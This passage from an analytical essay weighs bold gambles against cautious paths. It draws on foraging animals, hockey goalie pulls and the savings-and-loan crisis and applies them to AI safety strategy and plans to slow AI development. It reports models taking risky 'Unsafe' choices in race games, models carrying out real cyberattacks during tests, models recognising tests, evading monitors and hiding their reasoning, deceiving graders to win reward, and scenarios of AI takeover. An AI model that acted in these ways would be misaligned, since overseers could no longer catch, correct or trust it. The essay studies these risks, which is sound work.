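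Being behind had no consistent effect on the models. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. But when the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. Pham and colleagues point out that a player who keeps choosing Unsafe moves ahead faster, so the leaders may be the players that had already chosen it most often. GPT-5.4-nano's choices hardly depended on its position.

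The wording of the prompt mattered much more. Changing the executive's described attitude from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about how a move would change the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. These results are a poor guide to how an AI system would act if it were really losing something it valued.

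### Hungry animals

The energy-budget rule in biology is a precise version of the startup rule. A small bird in winter must store enough energy by dusk to survive the night. Suppose it can choose between two feeding sites with the same average yield, one steady and one variable. The rule predicts that it will choose the variable site if its current reserves plus its expected gains fall short of what it needs, and the steady site otherwise.

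For example, a bird might need 50 units by dusk but expect to finish with 45. If its final reserves follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 at the steady site and 10 at the variable one, its chance of survival is about 0.6% at the steady site and 31% at the variable one. If it expects to finish with 55, those chances become 99% and 69%.

The rule came from an experiment with yellow-eyed juncos, a North American songbird. As *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes it, juncos that were short of energy preferred a feeder with a variable number of seeds, while well-fed juncos preferred one that always gave the same number.

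Later tests have mostly failed to find this switch. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, report a count by Kacelnik and El Mouden in which only 10 of 35 studies found it. Some animals do the opposite. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, mice with enough food and water had no preference between a steady and a variable supply of sugar, but mice deprived of food or water avoided the variable supply. In *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task*, rats avoided variable food patches when travel between patches was quick and became indifferent to risk when it was slow. This fits the rule slightly better, since slow travel makes food harder to get, but under the rule they should have sought risk.

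One explanation is that the rule applies only to animals close to the survival threshold. *On the origin of risk sensitivity* (2015) argues that animals far above or below it gain little from either choice, so natural selection has not shaped their preferences much. Many laboratory animals may never be near starvation, even when hungry.

Houston and Rosenström add that low reserves are not always a reason to gamble. An animal that must survive many nights also needs to avoid starting the next day with almost no reserves, so it may be better off with a modest, reliable gain. It remains hard to explain why rats and monkeys often leave a variable option after a poor reward, since a bad result makes an animal near the threshold need the gamble more.

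The rule is therefore much sounder as mathematics than as a description of animal behavior. Unlike many human gamblers, an animal also suffers the whole loss from a failed gamble, so it has no incentive to take one that lowers its chance of survival.

### Gambles that people refuse

People also turn down gambles that would help them. Seale, Stein and Rapoport (2014), in *Hold or roll*, studied "jeopardy race games". In these games, a player can roll to gain ground, at the risk of a temporary setback, or hold to keep their gains and pass the turn to the opponent. In three experiments, players held too often, but they did so much less when they had to commit in advance to how long they would keep rolling.

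Larger prizes don't remove the problem. In *High-stakes failures of backward induction*, Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues analysed 10,071 rounds of a game on the American television show *The Price Is Right*. Three contestants take turns to spin a wheel marked in multiples of 5 up to 100. Each can stop after one spin or add a second, and the highest total of 100 or less wins a place in a final with prizes worth tens of thousands of dollars. A first contestant who spins 65 should spin again, despite a 65% chance of going over 100, because two opponents still have to play.

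When contestants who went first made mistakes, they nearly always stopped too early. The best explanation was that many thought only about beating the next contestant and ignored the third. Over about four decades of data, the estimated share of decisions made in this short-sighted way fell from 65% in the earliest part to 18% in the latest.

Ice hockey provides a clearer test of what to do when losing. A team normally has a goalkeeper and five other players. When it is behind near the end, it can replace the goalkeeper with a sixth attacker and leave its own goal empty. *Pulling the Goalie* (Asness and Brown, 2018) estimated the effect from the National Hockey League's 2015–16 season. With both goalkeepers in place, each team has a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. If one team removes its goalkeeper, its chance rises to 1.18%, but its opponent's rises to 2.58%.

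At these rates, the move raises the losing team's chance of scoring the next goal over the last minute from 3.8% to 6.4%, and the opponent's from 3.8% to 14%. It therefore worsens the team's goal difference on average. But losing by two goals earns no fewer points in the league standings than losing by one, so a team that is one goal down should still make the move.

Asness and Brown calculated that a team one goal down should remove its goalkeeper with 5 minutes 40 seconds left, and a team two goals down with 11 minutes 40 seconds left. According to CHANCE's *A Modification to Pull the Goalie that Takes the State of Play into Account*, they used scoring rates about two-thirds higher for both teams once the goalkeeper is off. Yet the revised advice in The Spokesman-Review's *Here’s why the Kraken and other NHL teams are pulling goalies earlier* is similar, at 6 minutes 10 seconds and 13 minutes.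 The advice depends more on how much the extra attacker helps. If the losing team's scoring chance with six attackers were 25% lower, the best time would be about two and a half minutes from the end. If it were nearly 40% lower, the best time would be about one minute from the end.

Coaches wait much longer than this. Teams one goal down removed the goalkeeper with an average of 73 seconds left in the 2013–14 season and 97 seconds in 2020–21. In 2022, the coach Jared Bednar told The Spokesman-Review that many coaches felt comfortable doing it with three minutes left.

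Removing the goalkeeper at the best time would earn a team about 1.76 more points over an 82-game season than never doing so. In 2015–16, 24 of the 30 teams finished closer than that to a neighbour in the standings. But coaches lose only part of this, because most of them remove the goalkeeper eventually. For a team one goal down with 4 minutes 20 seconds left, the best strategy is worth about 0.08 points more than never removing the goalkeeper. At the original scoring rates, a coach who waits until 100 seconds remain still gains a little under 0.05 points, so waiting is a real but fairly small mistake.

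Asness and Brown think that coaches wait partly to protect their reputations. A coach who pulls the goalie with ten minutes left and loses 5–0 looks foolish, while one who waits and loses 2–1 looks unlucky. Coaches may therefore avoid a bold move they would be blamed for, even when caution loses the team points. In a 2018 game described in iNFOnews' *NHL teams are pulling the goalie earlier*, coach Jim Montgomery pulled his goalie early, and his team conceded a goal into the empty net and lost 4–1. Montgomery defended the decision, saying, "I thought the pulled-goalie situation actually worked. We just didn't score."

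### Gambling with other people's money

American savings and loan institutions in the 1980s had the opposite incentive. They lent deposits out as home mortgages, often at rates fixed for 30 years. When interest rates soared around 1980, they had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. By the end of 1982, more than 400 were insolvent, meaning they owed more than their tangible assets were worth.

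The federal government insured each deposit up to $100,000, so most depositors had no reason to leave. In 1983, repaying depositors at the insolvent institutions would have cost an estimated $25 billion, about four times what the insurance fund held. Regulators let many of these institutions stay open and lowered their capital requirements, while new laws allowed them to make riskier loans.

To see how this affected their owners' incentives, suppose an institution owes depositors $100 million and has $90 million in assets. It can keep the assets safe or invest them in a property project with a 30% chance of leaving it with $120 million and a 70% chance of leaving it with $50 million.

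| Average result, in millions of dollars | Keep the assets safe | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the assets | 90 | 71 |
| Owners receive | 0 | 6 |
| Insurer pays | 10 | 35 |

The gamble loses $19 million on average, but the owners prefer it because they keep any surplus and the insurer covers any shortfall. Economists call this "gambling for resurrection". Unlike a trailing hockey team's bet, which helps the whole team, the property project benefits only the owners.

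Many weak institutions behaved as this reasoning predicts. They offered high interest rates to attract insured deposits, grew quickly, and lent heavily on offices, shops and undeveloped land. Some institutions recovered, but falling interest rates after 1982 helped even those that had not gambled. When property prices collapsed, especially in Texas, the losses were far larger than in 1983.

Between 1986 and 1995, 1,043 savings and loan institutions failed, about a third of the industry. Economists at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation put the total cost at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion. The rest of the industry paid most of the remainder, so careful institutions helped cover the losses of reckless ones. Gambling for resurrection does not account for the whole cost, because fraud, falling oil prices and ordinary bad lending also contributed.

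In 1991, Congress told regulators to act earlier. If a bank's tangible capital falls to 2% of its assets, they must normally close it or take control within 90 days. An outside body therefore enforces the trigger while the owners still have something to lose.

### What carries over to AI

In these records, people who were behind did not reliably gamble well. Students gambled when it lowered their chances, while hockey coaches held back when a gamble would have raised theirs. An AI developer's eagerness to make a bold bet, or a safety researcher's reluctance to make one, is therefore weak evidence of whether the bet is good. It helps to ask what each of them would personally gain or lose. A researcher whose conventional project fails may keep a good reputation, like the coach who loses 2–1.

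Limited liability could push AI developers to gamble like the savings and loan owners. A company's shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If a developer worth $100 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, other people would bear at least nine-tenths of the cost. A developer close to bankruptcy would have even less to lose. This incentive is probably strongest for disasters that the company's leaders expect to survive, since human extinction would kill them too.

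The records are much less useful for judging whether a particular AI gamble would work. Asness and Brown based their scoring rates on more than 126,000 minutes of play with both goalkeepers in place and about 2,200 with one removed. They also knew exactly what counted as success. Anyone judging the release of a superintelligent system lacks both comparable data and an exact definition of success.

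Hockey coaches, like the river managers, get repeated trials. Even after the savings and loan crisis, which cost more than $150 billion, the United States could still pay the bill and change the law, but a failed all-in gamble on AI might leave a country unable to do either.

Famous gambles such as the FedEx one are even worse evidence, because people mostly hear about the ones that succeeded. If 100 failing companies each made a bet with a one-in-five chance of saving them, interviews with the 20 or so survivors would make the bet look certain to work. The interviews also wouldn't show how many of the 100 could have survived by cutting costs instead. Hockey records include the failed gambles, because the league keeps the result of every game, even those in which the opponent scored into the empty net.

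## Is the cautious path in AI safety failing?

To use the break-even condition, an actor must estimate the cautious path's chance of success. That path currently consists mainly of training each model to behave well, testing it before release, monitoring it in use and publishing a risk assessment. People can observe how well these steps work on current models, but can only estimate whether the steps will keep working on much more capable ones.

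### Low risk, mostly because of limited abilities

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its Claude models are safe. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section on misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

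The lack of a catastrophe so far is almost no evidence that alignment methods are sound, just as carrying bicycles is almost no evidence that a bridge can carry trucks. Today's models will not cause a catastrophe if the methods are sound, or if the methods are unsound but the models are too weak to do great harm. The record so far is therefore little help in estimating the cautious path's chances.

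The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. As a result, outsiders cannot check much of the evidence behind METR's published conclusions.

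The margin of safety also seems to be shrinking. In February, Anthropic rated the risk of its models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions as "very low". It raised this to "low" in August, after models carried out real cyberattacks during tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The February report also gave a "very low" rating to the separate risk that AI will automate AI research, but METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support that rating. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

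### Oversight is losing ground

To catch undesirable behavior by an AI agent, developers usually rely on a second AI system that reviews the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. In December 2026, researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026). The paper found that many of the properties that make it possible to catch such behavior are weakening.

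Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. Recent models also got past monitors more often than earlier ones did in simulated tests where the monitor saw only their actions. In its summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI stresses that alignment is not solved, which makes oversight more important. It does not think other methods can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

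Some of these properties weakened faster than the institute had anticipated, even though it already expected trouble. *Loss of Oversight*, its May forecast by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 interviews with experts at AI developers, governments, universities and nonprofits. In October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warned more broadly that AI abilities had advanced faster than several of the practices used to manage risk.

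In the casino problems, betting boldly made sense because the gambler was losing money on average. The institute's evidence suggests that one important part of AI safety is now losing ground too. But the institute was forecasting what was likely "without effective intervention", and some interventions are ordinary measures, such as keeping models' written reasoning readable.

### Whether safeguards fail together

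Developers do not expect any single safeguard to be reliable enough, so they use several and hope that one will catch what the others miss, an approach engineers call defence in depth. Suppose a developer has five layers of protection, each of which fails 20% of the time, and a disaster requires all five to fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 0.03%. If the layers always fail together, the chance is 20%, and the other four layers add no protection beyond the first.

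The truth is probably in between. Suppose a shared cause, such as a model that detects when people are testing it, sometimes disables all five layers at once. Suppose also that the layers otherwise fail independently, and that each still fails 20% of the time overall.

| Chance that a shared cause disables every layer | Chance that all five fail |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
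| 20% | 20% |

Even a 1% chance of a shared cause of failure makes disaster about thirty times as likely. Once that chance is substantial, it accounts for almost all of the risk. In the third row, adding a sixth layer with the same weakness would barely reduce the risk, whereas adding one without it would halve the risk even if that layer failed half the time.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven alignment techniques with seven conditions under which a technique might fail, to see how far the techniques share weaknesses. The conditions include sudden jumps in ability, models that learn early to fake good behaviour, and collusion between AI systems.

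The three techniques that are cheapest to use share almost all their weaknesses. In one, people rate a model's answers and training favours the answers they like. In another, an AI system does the rating, using principles that people have written. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger system. All three could fail if abilities jump, if a model fakes good behaviour from early in training, or if judging work is no easier than doing it. A developer that uses all three therefore has much less protection than it would get from three techniques with different weaknesses.

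One of the more promising combinations is AI debate with representation engineering. In debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which could expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned. Representation engineering changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai think it could work despite several problems that would defeat debate, including collusion. Together they would cover nearly every condition on the list. The main gap is that a model might learn good behaviour in training but apply it wrongly in new situations, a weakness of all but one of the seven techniques. Nobody had shown that debate works in a leading model, and the two methods may not be compatible.

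Another option is "Scientist AI", a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. It is a long shot, valuable mainly because it avoids many of the weaknesses other approaches share and so would tend to fail for different reasons than they do. It would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies in a race have little reason to build it. Dung and Mai suggest that public funding could support it instead.

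The analysis is a judgement by two researchers, who call it highly exploratory, and it contains no experiments. Their table and text are inconsistent about whether one technique is vulnerable to deception and collusion. They left out monitoring, which they consider a promising addition because it works so differently from training. AISI's findings make monitoring a less reassuring addition, since a model that is good at hiding its intentions could defeat both monitoring and training.

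### Plans that need every condition to hold

Many safety plans succeed only if every condition holds, unlike layered safeguards, where only one layer has to work. A plan might require that AI abilities grow gradually, that developers notice dangerous behaviour in time, that early AI systems can safely help with alignment research, that the results apply to later systems, and that competitors leave enough time for all this. Even if each condition seems likely, the plan can be more likely to fail than to succeed. With eight independent conditions, it has a 43% chance of success if each is 90% likely, and a 17% chance if each is 80% likely.

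Multiplying probabilities this way can also exaggerate the danger. Someone who wants a plan to look hopeless can split it into many steps and assign a little doubt to each. The conditions are also rarely independent. A developer whose tests are good enough to catch dangerous behaviour probably has better evidence about whether its alignment work is succeeding. If the eight conditions always held or failed together, the plan would have a 90% chance of success. Correlation therefore improves the odds of a plan that needs every condition to hold, although it worsens the odds for layered safeguards, where only one has to work.

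Alternatives help more than refining a single plan. If two entirely separate plans each have a 43% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 68%. This falls to 58% if the plans share four of the eight conditions each one needs. A single step can sometimes have alternatives too. For example, a plan may not need its AI research assistants to be aligned if people can reliably spot the misaligned ones.

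Anthropic's argument has both structures. It makes eight main claims about misalignment, some of which back each other up. For example, it claims that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that if it existed anyway, safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. But one claim is that Anthropic has thought of the right threats, and every other claim depends on it. Anthropic also acknowledges that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, or might recognize tests more often. Either would undermine several claims at once.

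Bold plans also depend on several conditions, which people frustrated with the cautious plan's flaws may overlook. A plan to build an aligned superintelligence before anyone else could require that a new technique works, that it keeps working at untested levels of ability, that it is ready before rivals launch, and that the superintelligence remains under the control of people who use it well. If these four conditions were independent and each had a 70% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all four would be 24%.

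### What experts estimate

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, is the best-known survey of AI researchers. In late 2023, they surveyed 2,778 people who had published papers at leading AI conferences. They asked different groups differently worded questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

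| What would cause this outcome | Median answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19% |

The outcome in the last row is only one way the outcome in the first row could happen, so it cannot be more likely, yet its median estimate is twice as high. Evidently, rewording the question can double the median answer. The averages are well above the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. All of the answers predate the AI systems of 2026.

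Other groups have been less worried. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median among "superforecasters", people with strong records on shorter-term questions, was about 0.4%. Nobody knows whether skill at short-term forecasting carries over to a question like this.

Prominent individuals often give higher figures. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said in December 2024 that there was a 10% to 20% chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years. In September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. A year later, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thought the chance of extinction within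 a decade was above 10%. These figures cover different outcomes and periods, so averaging them would make little sense.

In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) declines to give a probability but warns that humanity may not survive the arrival of AI agents smarter than any human. He thinks such agents could arrive within a couple of years, and he argues that competition pushes every leading developer to spend too little on safety.

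None of these figures measures *s* in the break-even condition. An expert who puts the risk at 10% does not necessarily give careful safety work a 90% chance of success, because the expert may expect governments to intervene, a bold project to succeed, or superintelligence to arrive much later than developers hope. Surveys have rarely included the more useful question of how likely things are to go well if developers and governments keep to their present course.

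The answer would also depend on time. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, has estimated that the risk of an AI takeover would be far lower with years of lead time than with almost none. If he is right, a bet that uses up lead time makes the cautious path less likely to succeed. Suppose an extra year would raise that path's chance of success from 30% to 50%. If a bet uses the whole year and fails, the actor is left with a 30% chance instead of 50%. The bet therefore needs about a 29% chance of success to be worthwhile, even if its failure does no other damage.

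### Two readings of the same evidence

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that whether Anthropic's approach looks adequate depends on how hard someone thinks the safety problem is. If the problem mostly requires competence and care, the company needs to fix some of its operations but could plausibly succeed. If it is much harder, the outlook is "rather grim for everyone". The wider debate about the default path also divides over how hard the problem is.

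On an optimistic view, people could succeed without doing anything especially impressive. Aligning AI systems of roughly human ability may be easy, because models trained on human writing are already good at interpreting what people mean by their instructions. Simple checks, such as training some AI systems to look for dangers in others, may also work better than pessimists expect. Aligned systems could then do much of the remaining safety research, produce a demonstration of danger that persuades governments to act, or secure computers well enough to contain more capable systems. Many human efforts succeed despite seeming chaotic to the people involved, as the eradication of smallpox did.

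Someone can think the cautious path still helps without thinking success is likely. One version of this view puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even if safety research hardly grows and produces no major surprises. If so, the actor is on the steep part of the S-shaped curve, where better tests, laws and security each raise the odds noticeably, and waiting for a miracle means giving up those gains.

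Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the default path will almost certainly fail. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AI systems through training and cannot choose the resulting goals. A superintelligent system whose goals differed from people's would have reason to take control, and it would succeed. They consider evidence from weaker systems a poor guide because the first real test comes with the first system able to take control, and nobody would survive to correct a mistake. They want governments to halt development everywhere, rather than have a developer gamble on building superintelligence first.

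The two sides disagree most about whether there will be a middle stage in which AI systems can do safety research but cannot yet defeat their overseers, and whether it will last long enough. There is now some evidence for each side. AI systems do a large share of research at the leading companies, so the labour that the hopeful reading depends on is arriving. But developers also rely much more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, than they did when that reading took shape, and this gives models more chances to gain reward by deceiving whoever grades them. If oversight keeps weakening during the middle stage, people may not be able to tell whether the AI's safety research is honest.

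The observations of 2026 make confidence in the cautious path look unwise, but they fall far short of showing that its chance of success is near zero. That conclusion still rests on theoretical arguments about systems nobody has observed, and most experts who have given numerical estimates disagree with it.

### The same bet at 5%, 30% and 80%

Disagreements of this size change what an actor should do. For a hypothetical bet with a 15% chance of success, the table compares the cautious path's chance of success with the total chance if the actor takes the bet. That total depends on how much of the cautious path's chance remains if the bet fails.

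| Cautious path alone | Bet leaves nothing (all-in gamble) | Bet leaves half | Bet leaves nine-tenths (long shot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 17% | 19% |
| 30% | 15% | 28% | 38% |
| 80% | 15% | 49% | 76% |

Someone who gives the cautious path a 5% chance of success should take the bet in all three forms. At 30%, only the long shot is worth taking. At 80%, none is, although the long shot would lower the chance of success by only four percentage points. Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism and a moderate version of the hopeful reading can therefore both justify funding unusual research, but only the pessimism can justify bets that damage the alternatives.

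### The cost of wrongly believing you are losing

Suppose an all-in gamble has a 15% chance of success. An actor who thinks the cautious path has a 5% chance expects the gamble to triple the chance of success. If the cautious path's true chance is 30%, the gamble halves it, and if it is 80%, the gamble lowers it by 65 percentage points. An actor who makes the opposite mistake, refusing the gamble because they believe the cautious path has a 30% chance when it really has 5%, gives up only 10 points.

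How sure a pessimist must be before gambling depends on how likely the cautious path is to succeed if the pessimist is wrong. If an all-in gamble has a 15% chance of success and the cautious path has either a 5% or an 80% chance, the gamble is the better choice only for someone at least 87% sure that the cautious path's chance is 5%. If the higher figure is 30% instead of 80%, being 60% sure is enough. A gamble that could end in something worse than ordinary failure would require more confidence.

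Believing that the cautious path is failing can also make it more likely to fail. If researchers decide that monitoring and testing are hopeless and leave to pursue bolder ideas, monitoring and testing get worse. Suppose this lowers the cautious path's chance of success from 30% to 10%. A gamble with a 15% chance, which was a mistake when they left, is now the better option, and later observers may conclude that the pessimists were right all along.

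People can also have a motive to believe that the cautious path is failing. A researcher who prefers deep theory to meetings with regulators has a motive to believe that only a theoretical breakthrough could help. A developer that wants to launch has a motive to believe that everyone else's caution has already failed. These beliefs may still be true, but the motives are a reason to ask for evidence that would convince someone who doesn't share them.

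### Evidence that could change the estimate

The most useful evidence would come from a test on which a sound safety programme and a failing one would probably get different results. Suppose an actor is 90% sure that the cautious path has a 5% chance of success and thinks there is a 10% possibility that it has an 80% chance. The average is 12.5%, so the all-in gamble, at 15%, looks slightly better. Now suppose the programme faces a demanding test that it would pass 90% of the time if sound and 30% of the time if not. A pass would lower the actor's confidence in the 5% figure from 90% to 75% and raise the cautious path's average chance to about 24%, making the gamble the worse choice.

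Developers could use current models to test whether safeguards share failures. They could plant 500 examples of misbehaviour and record which ones each safeguard misses. If two safeguards each miss 100 and their failures are independent, they should miss about 20 of the same examples. If they miss 80 of the same examples, the second safeguard adds very little. The result would replace part of Dung and Mai's judgement with measurement, but only for the kinds of misbehaviour that people had thought to plant.

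Repeating the existing reviews would also help. If METR agrees that risk is low for models that could plainly cause a catastrophe, because their safeguards and alignment training have held up, that would be much stronger evidence for the cautious path than its 2026 verdict. If reviewers still could not rule out misalignment in such models, the evidence would favour the pessimists. AISI can also keep comparing its forecasts with its test results, which would show whether developers' fixes are slowing the loss of oversight.

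This evidence can correct a mistaken belief only if it reaches people who can act on it, and redactions like Anthropic's make that harder.

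## The bets proposed for AI, compared

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". He had been saying much the same thing for months, though the date made it look like a joke. He thought humanity would almost certainly fail to solve alignment in time, and wanted to give people who agreed a reason to keep working. The argument that followed was about what people should do if they are sure the default path will fail and have no good bet to replace it.

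### Dignity or outs

Yudkowsky measures dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds earns one bit of dignity. Raising the odds from 1:1,000 to 2:1,000 earns as much as raising them from 1:1 to 2:1, although the first adds about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of survival and the second adds about 17. Because bits add up, ten projects worth one bit each would raise odds of 1:1,000 to roughly even, though Yudkowsky warned readers not to expect this.

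Scoring plans in bits also makes some gambles less attractive. Suppose a plan is equally likely to double or halve the odds of survival. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000, the plan raises the average chance of survival from 0.1% to about 0.125%, because at the flat lower end of the S-shaped curve, doubling the odds adds more to that chance than halving them removes. In bits, the gain and loss cancel, so the plan scores zero on average. Someone who trusted those probabilities should still choose the plan, but nobody can estimate odds that low to within a factor of two.

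Yudkowsky rejects desperate schemes mainly on practical grounds. People tell themselves that they are doomed unless some assumption is true, so they may as well assume it, and they usually make more than one such assumption. A plan that depends on three of them, each with a one-in-ten chance of being true, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working. He also thinks that in a field as untested as this, a plan that looks 40% likely to work has practically no chance, and that such plans take people and money away from realistic work that could make use of a lucky surprise.

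Yudkowsky expected some readers to conclude that desperate times permit lying or theft, and answered that such acts would not save anyone. A person who considers robbing a bank to help the poor tends to think about the money and forget the chance of arrest, the damage to the cause's reputation and what happens if others copy the idea. Deceiving the public about the danger of AI might bring in resources for a while. But if a real chance of survival appeared, people would have to trust each other quickly, and they would have no reason to trust known liars. Someone who breaks ethical rules and fails anyway has done wrong without achieving anything. Yudkowsky argues that desperate people are bad judges of when a forbidden act would work, though he does not prove that one never could.

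In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish accepts the aim of raising the log-odds but finds the talk of dying demotivating. He prefers the idea of an "out" from the card game Magic: The Gathering, which is a draw that could still win a losing game. A player who is far behind and tries only to limit the damage will almost always lose, so a good player works out which draws would help and prepares for them, even if they are unlikely.

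The comparison with card games has a weakness, which Ladish partly acknowledges. A player with two outs, or winning cards, among the forty left in the deck knows that the next draw has a 5% chance of saving the game. Nobody has a comparable list of the possibilities for AI, so a supposed out may be only a hope. Ladish answers that people have to find a real out before they can play to it. Those without one should look for better alignment methods, exceptionally able researchers or policies that buy time, instead of settling for the closest thing to a plan. He adds that the idea does not justify crazy or violent schemes, since most of them would not work.

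Ladish thinks his strategy is the same as Yudkowsky's and only the mindset differs. Yudkowsky's mindset may lead people to give up, while Ladish's may lead them to mistake a comforting possibility for a plan. With either mindset, people still have to work out which of the proposed bets could actually succeed.

### How much will, and how much time

Greenblatt sorts the options by how much political will they need and how much lead time they provide. He and five others wrote AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 that recommends a course of action instead of predicting one. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* summarises the scenario's main alternatives, which range from a deal between superpowers to an open race.

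| Plan | Whose will it needs | What they do | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and Chinese governments | Agree to a verified slowdown | About a decade |
| B | The US government | Sabotages rival projects, chiefly China's | As long as the sabotage works |
| C | The leading company | Spends its lead on safety | 1 to 12 months |
| D | Safety staff at a company that is racing | Do what they can | Very little |

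No one person can choose among all four plans. A safety researcher whose employer is determined to race cannot choose Plan A, and can only make the best of Plan D while trying to make the other plans more likely. Mowshowitz thinks the world is mostly on Plan D.

Moving up the scale matters because even Plan C is dangerous. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote draft notes on how a responsible company should carry it out. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* reports that they think a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even then, and that they expect real companies to behave much less reasonably than that. They therefore want the leading company to use some of its AI labour to buy time, for example by developing ways to verify an international agreement or demonstrating dangers to governments.

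*AI 2040* also describes a Plan S, in which governments shut down advanced AI development altogether.

### A slowdown or halt by treaty

On the default path in *AI 2040*, companies and countries race, and superintelligence arrives in 2030. Under Plan A, the United States and China delay it until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how two governments that distrust each other might manage this. Few companies can design or make AI chips, so the two countries station inspectors in the factories and allow sales only to licensed customers. They also trace the chips already in use, and are expected to find about 98.5% of them. Each country moves its chips to data centres that the other can audit. The two then raise the permitted level of AI ability together and pause in the mid-2030s, when systems are about as capable as the best human experts. Those systems spend the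 following years working on alignment.

The authors doubt the deal would last, so they do not recommend a much longer delay. The last remaining nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips might also be able to secretly build superintelligence in a little over a decade, and hiding the training will get easier as it gets cheaper.

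In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, discusses the chances of Plan A. The plan's authors put the probability that it or something like it happens at 5–20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo thinks there is about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

These two figures describe different failures. If governments never adopt the plan, campaigners have lost time and money, but the default path is about as risky as before. The 15% risk of catastrophe applies only after adoption. Adopting Plan A is therefore worthwhile for anyone who thinks the default path has less than an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Whether to campaign for it depends on how much a campaign would help. If the default path has a 30% chance, a campaign that raised the probability of adoption from 10% to 12% would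 raise the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe by 1.1 percentage points, which would be a large return for a few dozen people's work.

A deal that collapsed could leave the world worse off than no deal, because chips would accumulate while it lasted. Kokotajlo thinks a resumed race might start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. His team therefore wants a way to disable or destroy the chips built under the deal if it collapses. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's new data centres. Or the United States could build its data centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's machines without attacking the other's territory. Such measures raise *r* in the break-even condition, the fraction of the cautious path's chance that remains after a failed bet. They cannot restore the original position completely,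 because people would keep what they had learned, and Plan A requires companies to publish nearly all their research.

Another version would limit the number of chips and let algorithms improve. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement estimated this could provide 15 to 30 years of extra time in many cases. If the deal broke down, companies would need time to build more chips, so the race would restart more slowly. Kokotajlo is somewhat sympathetic to limiting chips, but thinks new AI methods are riskier than more computing power because they could break the techniques that keep systems aligned.

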